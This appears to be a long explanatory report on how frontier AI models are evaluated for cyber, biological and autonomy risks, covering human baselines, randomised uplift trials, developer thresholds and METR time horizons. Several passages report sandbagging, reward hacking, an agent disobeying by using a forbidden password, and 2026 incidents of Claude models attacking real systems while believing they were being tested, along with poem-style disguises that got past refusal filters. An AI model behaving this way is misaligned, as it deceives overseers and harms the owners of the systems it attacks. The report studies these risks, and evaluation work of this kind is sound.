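Many evaluators instead rely on expert judgement, which is cheaper but gives only estimates of difficulty until people attempt the tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year of experience and expert-level tasks as typically needing more than ten. Rodriguez and colleagues also used expert judgement to sort their challenges, and calibrated it against public tasks.

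*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. The researchers studied 41 people in a university-level competition with 17 newly written challenges, then ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. New challenges avoid contamination, but the baseline still describes only people who enter hacking competitions and agree to take part in a study. Goemans and colleagues share this concern, since volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. A criminal who expects a large ransom has more reason to keep trying than a student who receives $10 for completing a study.

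Human baselines also become harder to collect as models improve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, so UK AISI could not estimate their time horizons with any precision. Measuring them would require longer tasks and skilled people willing to spend days or weeks on each one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This could happen if the model recognised a test and wanted to avoid restrictions. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is now old, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists concealed capabilities among the problems evaluators still have to solve.

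Fine-tuning is a partial check for hidden skill. If a model improves suddenly after training on a few examples of successful attacks, it may already have had the skill. But the test can miss a hidden skill if the examples are poor or teach a method that doesn't suit the model.

Recognising a test can also make a model more aggressive. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models attacked real systems while reasoning that they were in a simulation. When a model tries its hardest in an obvious exercise, the results may be an accurate measure of its ability but a misleading guide to how it would behave elsewhere. Penetration testers rarely have to consider whether the test changes the target, because a server has the same flaws whether or not anyone is testing it.

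### From capability to the cost of an attack

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability is not enough to measure risk, because the model might excel at a task that never held attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to address this by studying real attacks first and basing the tests on them.

They analysed more than 12,000 recorded instances of AI use in cyber incidents, along with other threat intelligence, and chose seven typical kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, SQL injection (the database attack described earlier), attacks on unknown vulnerabilities, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. They divided each attack into the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, such as stealing data.

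They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time and money. Part of the evidence came from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches. The rest came from ten of Google's offensive security experts, who estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the working days and direct costs of each stage, and the researchers counted as a bottleneck any stage that made up at least 10 per cent of the total.

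Weaponisation (preparing the exploit or malware) was a bottleneck in nine cases and took 36 per cent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance took 19 per cent and installation only 3 per cent. An AI model that halved the resources needed for weaponisation would therefore reduce the total for a typical attack by 18 per cent, while one that eliminated those needed for installation would reduce it by only 3 per cent. A high score on installation tasks should therefore cause less concern than a moderate score on writing exploits.

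The researchers chose 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills behind these bottlenecks. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) add in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that earlier evaluations often neglected evasion and persistence, which means keeping access to a system after breaking in. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on operational security, which includes evasion. It solved 40 per cent of those challenges and about 6 per cent of the exploitation challenges, so a suite with only exploitation challenges would have missed the model's main strength.

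This is the best example of security experience improving a capability evaluation. Mandiant's kind of evidence is available only to people who investigate breaches, and the cost estimates required an understanding of attacks. The statistics are weaker because a single attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The estimates also assume the attacker is as skilled as a Google professional. A stage that takes a professional two days might be impossible for a novice, so a model could help a beginner most with the stages that are cheapest for an expert. Finally, at least part of the data on AI use comes from known hacking groups' activity on Google's own Gemini, which excludes attackers whom nobody noticed.

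*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) goes further and tries to quantify risk. It estimates how likely each step of an attack is to succeed without AI, and how that probability should change when a model reaches a given score on benchmarks such as Cybench. For one scenario, cybersecurity experts estimated these changes, with uncertainty ranges. The researchers also tried using language models as estimators, to cover more than a human panel could.

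This makes the reasoning easier to check, because a critic can dispute a single estimate. But the link between benchmark scores and risk is still a matter of opinion, and Cybench can no longer separate the strongest models. Two models with perfect scores would receive the same risk estimate even if one were far more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk thresholds in 2024 because they thought the numbers would imply more rigour than anyone could provide.

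### Where developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds that six of its members had in place in January 2026. It found two common concerns: that a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out a complete attack without human help.

The thresholds differ enough that a model could cross one company's and not another's. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. One of Meta's covers the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that follows good security practice. OpenAI's "high" level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed definition of "significant" help or of state-of-the-art security. It adds that most frameworks barely address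 highly skilled attackers, who could do the most damage.

Microsoft's framework has four levels for offensive cyber operations:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Help gather public information about threats, but not meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | Help a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing, spoofing or social engineering by automating parts of the preparation, but not the attack itself |
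| High | Give an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown vulnerabilities or developing complex malware |
| Critical | Give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable well-resourced experts to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets |

All four levels describe the help a model gives a person, and none contains a number. Exploitation scores are useful evidence for the rating but aren't enough to determine it, because somebody still has to judge what the attacker could have done without the model. Since Microsoft's assessment considers what is already available, an unchanged model could receive a lower rating next year if equally good free models appear by then.

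The order of the levels is also slightly odd. A model that guides a beginner through exploiting a major vulnerability seems to meet the definition of "critical", even if the resulting attack is not disruptive enough to count as "high". People with security experience could probably classify such cases sensibly, but they might disagree with each other.

The Forum recommends basing the decision on several kinds of evidence, because no single evaluation is likely to be conclusive. It also recommends paying particular attention to whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, developing complex malware and attacking a hardened target. It remains unclear which combination of results should count as crossing a threshold.

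### Trials of people with and without a model

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, but the comparison is unreliable if people choose their own group. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams chose which group to enter, though, and people who build hacking agents may already be better hackers.

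*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It follows one novice who used an AI agent on five challenges and compares the results with those of 29 people who entered the previous year's competition. A case study can show how a beginner works with an agent, but another beginner might have done much better or worse.

Random assignment removes this difficulty because chance decides who gets the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three multi-step attacks. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

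The effects were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the model raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the early questions, which suggests that the model helped them start or encouraged them to continue. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

The models may have made a difference even though the result was not significant. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30 per cent completed the task without the models and 48 per cent with them. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the data would be consistent with no effect or a very large one. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many people. The harder attacks were even less informative, because a trial can't detect moderate help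 if nearly everyone in both groups fails.

The models' safeguards also complicate the result, because half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured what people could do with the released products, and unguarded models might have helped them more. A laboratory trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), avoided this problem by using models without safety classifiers.

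RAND soon got a very different result when Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants were given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process froze.

The models were newer, and an agent that could run commands had replaced a chatbot that gave advice, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. RAND researchers ran the agent, so the conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same is an inference, although a plausible one given how little the researchers had to do.

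The second study had no comparison group, but the earlier trial can largely serve as one. If almost nobody completes the harder attacks unaided and an agent completes them all, the difference is clear without careful statistics. When a model completes an attack alone, anyone who can operate it gains roughly that ability. But a model's failure alone doesn't set an upper limit on uplift, because a person working with it might have supplied the missing step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls its autonomous challenges a meaningful proxy for uplift, which is more convincing for the challenges the model solved than for those it failed.

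Trials are also slow. RAND published its first study in May 2026, about nine months after the models it tested were state of the art, though the follow-up appeared only four weeks later. Ethics also limit what volunteers can do in "live-fire" exercises, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* mentions. Researchers can't ask them to attack a working hospital, for example.

Choosing what to measure is also a problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that the model helps, when it may instead waste a person's time with false leads. Completion rates also miss what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. A competent criminal who uses an agent to attack 100 companies instead of five may be no more likely to break into any one of them. A trial that measures only completion rates would find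 no effect, even though the harm could be 20 times as great.

### Where a penetration testing team would need help

Suppose a company asks its penetration testers whether a new model reaches Microsoft's "high" level. They could start well, because they would know from incident reports and their own work which attackers target hospitals or power companies, which stage of an attack tends to defeat the less skilled ones, and which tasks would fairly represent that stage.

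Security red-teamers would soon need a machine-learning engineer to fine-tune the model and build a harness that can run for days. They would also need someone to set the number of attempts in advance, because penetration testers are used to stopping when an attack works, and that habit could mislead them. If a team stopped after its first success, on the third attempt, it would record a success rate of one in three for a model that might succeed only once in 20 attempts.

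If the model could not complete attacks alone, the team would have to test it with people. This requires a researcher who can recruit participants of the right skill, assign them at random and calculate beforehand how many the trial needs. The testers would also help interpret the results, because whether an 18-point improvement is "meaningful" depends on how many real attackers lack only that skill, and on how quickly defenders could respond if those attackers acquired it.

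## Biological evaluations

A security team running biological evaluations needs outside help from the first step, building the threat model. Biological attacks are too rare to have produced anything like the incident reports that penetration testers learn from, so evaluators have to ask people who have worked with pathogens which steps would stop a beginner.

Choosing a task is also harder in biology than in hacking. In a hacking test, evaluators can replace the stolen data with a random string, and the attack stays the same. A pathogen has no equivalent substitute, because the danger lies in what the attacker makes. The law is also stricter, since a client can authorise a break-in in writing but cannot authorise anyone to make a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore use written questions or harmless organisms to test skills that dangerous work shares with ordinary science. Neither method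 shows directly whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak.

### Questions written by virologists

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can advise a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience, and 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions based on problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

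Penetration testers could not have written the VCT's questions or checked the answers. Someone who writes a hacking puzzle can run a script to prove that the solution works, but the correct answer in the VCT is the one that a few virologists agree on. SecureBio found several cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one. It isn't obvious which answer was right, and finding out would require running the experiment.

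To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their stated specialities, and they scored 22.1 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on their matched questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, had come out in February 2024, more than a year before anyone made this comparison.

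The low human score may partly reflect the question format. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the respondent has to pick out all the correct ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. If an expert judges each of five statements correctly 74 per cent of the time, and the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵). A model that judges each statement correctly 85 per cent of the time would score 44 per cent. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert without knowing nearly twice as much.

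SecureBio stresses that the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is. It covers only standard techniques that scientists use every day, and its makers left out material they judged too dangerous. A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

Simplifying a test can also remove some of the skills it measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for a text-only version of the VCT, which leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that need an image. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the remaining questions, so these are about as hard as the ones left out. But a model's score on them is no evidence that it can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, which is much of what a beginner would want from it.

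ProtocolQA, another kind of test, is closer to the security approach. Its makers put a mistake into a published laboratory procedure and ask which step needs correcting. They know the answer because they planted the error, much as the author of a hacking puzzle plants a flaw. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) reports a score of 93.7 per cent for the company's model, counting only the questions the model answered. Finding a planted mistake in a text is easier than finding one's own mistake at the bench, where nobody has written down what actually happened.

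### A trial with 153 novices

To learn whether good answers help people do laboratory work, researchers have to watch people attempt it. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, or were short. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

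The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless stand-in. Staff gave safety training but no procedures, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

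The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

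Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, a modest benefit therefore seems likely and a very large one unlikely.

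The trial was inconclusive because the work was harder than Active Site had expected. It had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. The internet group's rate was only 6.6 per cent, which gave the trial a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

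Few organisations could run a wet-lab trial (one that involves physical laboratory work) on this scale. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which adds up to around 22,600 hours of laboratory time for a single comparison. Building CVE-Bench, the web-exploitation suite, took less than a twentieth of that time, and evaluators can run it again on every new model, whereas a wet-lab trial has to start again with new participants each time.

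OpenAI has tried simulation as a cheaper substitute. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's documentation of a test in which Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data without further instructions. Such a test can be repeated, but its results depend on how faithfully the software imitates a laboratory. OpenAI also says it has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

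### What held the novices back

Many people took Active Site's result as proof that biology depends on practical skill that text can't convey. The original data seemed to support this view. In one core task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and the researchers recorded that 56 had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the rest had apparently failed at the lab work.

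*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that reaches a different conclusion. The participants' notebooks showed that many of those 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a combination that could not have worked, and four more chose an unsuitable method. That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

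The models had often given bad advice about a choice that people can make entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. However, the 41 per cent figure may overstate the novices' practical skills, because those who made the right choice may have been better at the whole task.

People outside the field can easily miss this kind of error. Everyone agreed on how many people had succeeded, but biologists had to go through notebooks to find out why the others had failed. A security team, by contrast, can usually read the log of a failed attack and see the reason without outside help.

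In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But almost nobody managed the full sequence. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

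There is good evidence that teaching through text has limits. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or a careful hand movement looks like. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less confident that the models were helping. How they used the models may partly explain this, since 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

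Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult questions and computing tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

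That last result complicates elicitation. In a hacking test, engineers can improve the harness and run the model again. When a person is using the model, its performance partly depends on that person's questions and judgement, and a participant who has already seen the task cannot attempt it fresh. The two studies also show that the choice of test matters a great deal. For much the same models, a developer could cite a fourfold improvement or a statistically insignificant one, although the two figures measure different things and are not strictly comparable.

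### Microsoft's thresholds

Microsoft rates models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, and its levels depend on whom the model helps and with what.

| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer questions about developing and delivering a CBRN attack, or gives only public information |
| Medium | Gives some help to an expert, with PhD-level education in a related field, who is developing a known threat |
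| High | Gives meaningful help to such an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person (with a STEM education, for example) with a known one |
| Critical | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |

A single score cannot place a model in this table. To rule out the top two levels by experiment, evaluators would have to recruit experts, people with a general scientific education, and novices, and compare each group's work with and without the model. A result from one group could not be assumed to hold for the others. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

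Active Site's participants are hard to place in Microsoft's skill categories. About 82 per cent came from scientific or technical fields, which fits Microsoft's description of a medium-skilled person, but they were beginners at laboratory work. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not involve anything like delivery, whereas the "high" and "critical" levels mostly concern people who both develop and deliver a weapon.

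Novel threats are even harder to measure. Nobody can build one to test whether the model's idea works, so experts have to judge a written plan, and a convincing plan would itself be dangerous. The rating also covers fields with so little in common that a virologist could not judge a model's advice on nuclear material.

The lowest level has a different problem. It includes models that do not respond, even though safeguards alone may explain the lack of response. Microsoft assigns its first rating before applying mitigations, so the rating makes most sense for a helpful-only version of the model.

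### Meta's assessment of Muse Spark Contemplating

Meta's June 2026 assessment shows how a developer can reach a decision without running a trial for each release. Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of the company's Muse Spark model in which several agents work on a problem together. It scored 51.9 per cent on the VCT, against 49.7 for the ordinary version, and 60.9 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 55.7. It did slightly worse than the ordinary version on a similar test of molecular biology. Outside consultants with long experience in biodefence, from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio, helped with the threat models, test design and interpretation of the results.

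Meta concluded that it could not rule out "high risk" for the model without safeguards. This is a cautious way to use weak evidence, because Meta requires safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the risk, without needing an expensive trial to prove that the model would help an attacker. It released the model only in its own chat service and judged that the safeguards there reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

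The scores are limited measures of ability. Meta left out the questions that the model refused, so if the model refused the most sensitive ones, the scores cover only the rest. Meta also did not fine-tune the model on dangerous material, reasoning that users of a chat service cannot do so. That is sensible for the release Meta was planning, but someone who stole the model could fine-tune it.

Because the unprotected model may be dangerous, the decision depends on the safeguards, which Meta tested in more detail. It used BioTIER, a set of 501 requests about dangerous biology. The model refused 95.4 per cent of them, which implies that it answered about 23. Meta then disguised the requests in five ways. The refusal rate stayed above 91 per cent for each, and writing the requests as poems was the most effective disguise.

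### What security testers can do

Security teams will find this last part of Meta's work familiar. All five disguises were fixed templates, and Meta says it may add attacks that adapt to the model's responses. An experienced tester would start with adaptive attacks, since a real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws, are now also used in biology. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites one that OpenAI set up for GPT-5.5.

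A tester can get a model to answer a forbidden question without knowing any biology, but only a specialist could say which of those 23 replies mattered. Specialists also have to write the list of forbidden questions because, as Meta points out, non-experts may not recognise every harmful agent or procedure. A security team working alone could therefore test the filters thoroughly against an incomplete list.

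The clearest success of security methods in biology is a study of how DNA orders are screened. Companies that make DNA for laboratories check each order for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI could redesign a toxin so that the screening software would not recognise it. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist with expertise in protein engineering, used AI design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin on a computer, and worked with DNA companies to test whether the screening would catch them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says that the altered sequences passed through existing filters.

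Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that some screening tools could not reliably detect sequences for altered proteins. After their makers patched them, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to keep their function. The researchers used computer predictions to judge this likelihood and did not test the proteins in a laboratory. Some tools can also perform well below the average. The patches are still a large practical improvement, since companies around the world have adopted them.

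The researchers treated the flaw as a "zero-day", the security term for a vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz took advice from the head of Microsoft's security division, and the group followed a process modelled on the computer emergency response teams that coordinate software fixes. They worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months and published in *Science* in October 2025, once the patches were in wide use.

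Software researchers often publish the details of a flaw after the company fixes it, but in this case the most sensitive data and code remain restricted even though patches exist. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that scientists who want access must apply to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and state who they are and how they plan to use the material. A committee of experts reviews each request.

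Microsoft's AI Red Team did none of this work. Only two of the project's twelve contributors, Horvitz and Wittmann, were from Microsoft, and the company's account of the project does not mention the team. The others came from DNA companies, makers of screening software, research organisations and a university. The study is therefore good evidence that biologists can use security methods, but it provides little evidence about whether penetration testers can evaluate biology. It also tested a safeguard rather than measuring how much an AI model would help a person make a toxin.

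### Results that nobody can publish

Restricted findings are a bigger problem for capability evaluations, where there may be nothing to patch. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and tried to draw out ideas for biological threats that are not public. They worked under strict security and shared no details beyond the testing group.

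OpenAI published only the two experts' overall verdict that the model is weak at this and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Turner calls the approach new and interesting. But two people's judgement of a conversation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and outsiders can't examine the prompts or the answers. If the experts had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had even more reason to keep it secret. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a company that doubts a claimed exploit can ask to see it run.

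Keeping test material secret does at least keep it out of a model's training data. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could predict the outcomes of biology experiments, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. Getting unpublished results takes trust and contacts within the field, which a security team would have to build from scratch.

### Whether hiring biologists is enough

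A security team that hired a few biologists would become much better at testing biological safeguards. The biologists could draw up the list of forbidden requests and judge the answers that got through, while the testers attacked the safeguards. They could also improve the threat models and tell the team when a benchmark score means less than it seems to. Microsoft's team, which includes a bioweapons specialist, already works partly this way.

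A few hires would not be enough to measure capability, because biological expertise is narrow. On the VCT, virologists with years of experience got most questions wrong even in their own specialities, and SecureBio needed 68 of them to write the test. A team with two or three biologists would still have to consult outside experts for most subjects, as Meta did. Its own biologists would be most useful in choosing the right experts and questioning their results.

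Trials need an institution as well as experts. Active Site had a biosafety laboratory, ethics board approval, an independent statistician to assign participants to groups, and advisers from virology, biosecurity and national security who also considered whether publishing was safe. Even so, its trial had too few successes to answer its main question.

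## Autonomy and loss-of-control evaluations

A security team's methods apply more readily to autonomy evaluations than to biology evaluations, because the model works on a computer, evaluators can reset the environment between attempts, and a program can often check the result. But people use "autonomy" for two different questions: how long and difficult a task a model can finish alone, and whether it would act against its operators' wishes.

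Suppose a company has an AI agent spend a weekend speeding up its training software. If the agent gives up on Saturday morning, it lacks the ability to do the job. If it finishes the job but uses an administrator's password it was told not to touch, the problem is disobedience, which a more capable model might make worse. A weak model might try to disobey and fail, and a model capable of serious sabotage might never attempt it.

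### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of the ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Like AISI's horizons for hacking, METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, but the model has to complete them only half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon isn't the time a model can work unattended.

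The procedure begins with tasks of very different lengths, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them. A person takes about 3 seconds to pick out the file of commands from a list of four file names, 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and 8 hours to rewrite parts of a slow trading program to run on a graphics chip.

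The researchers then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, if two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

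Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times. Many tasks have an obvious pass mark, but some, such as making a program faster, have scores that can keep rising. For the eight-hour research tasks, the researchers set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results. It gives the probability p that the model completes a task:

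p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 would complete about 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks and 20 per cent of 10-hour tasks. That β is realistic for early-2025 models, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

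The curve describes an average, and individual tasks can be far from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What autonomy tests share with hacking tests

METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and its other tasks need much the same setup of an isolated environment, a harness and a budget. On long tasks, the model has to notice and recover from its mistakes, as it would on a cyber range. AISI groups its cyber work under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR has moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI developed, so an engineer who has run hacking tests in Inspect could run many autonomy tests without learning a new system.

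Security testers would also recognise reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Years of looking for unintended ways into systems should make them good at finding such shortcuts in a test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. The judges on ExploitGym did similar work when they rejected exploits that used the wrong flaw.

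Timing people on tasks is less familiar work, but it takes fewer hours than a laboratory trial. METR timed 148 tasks using 2,529 hours of human attempts, and it could reuse those timings for later models. Active Site's trial of novices took about nine times as long and produced one comparison. Autonomy therefore belongs with cyber rather than with the other domains, at least when evaluators are measuring ability.

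This advantage shrinks as models improve, because testing them requires longer tasks, and timing people on those tasks takes more work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A security company could supply some of those specialists, but only for the security tasks.

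### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By January 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that were hard enough.

METR then built harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year. Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. Changes to the tasks may explain some of the difference. When METR expanded its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although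 most of the models were the same.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with METR's figure. If the curve has the slope from the earlier example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 42 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. METR's method also leaves out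 people who failed, who would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

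It is also unclear how well the horizons carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained so that a newcomer can attempt them. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, and that the models' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take someone who knows the project 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

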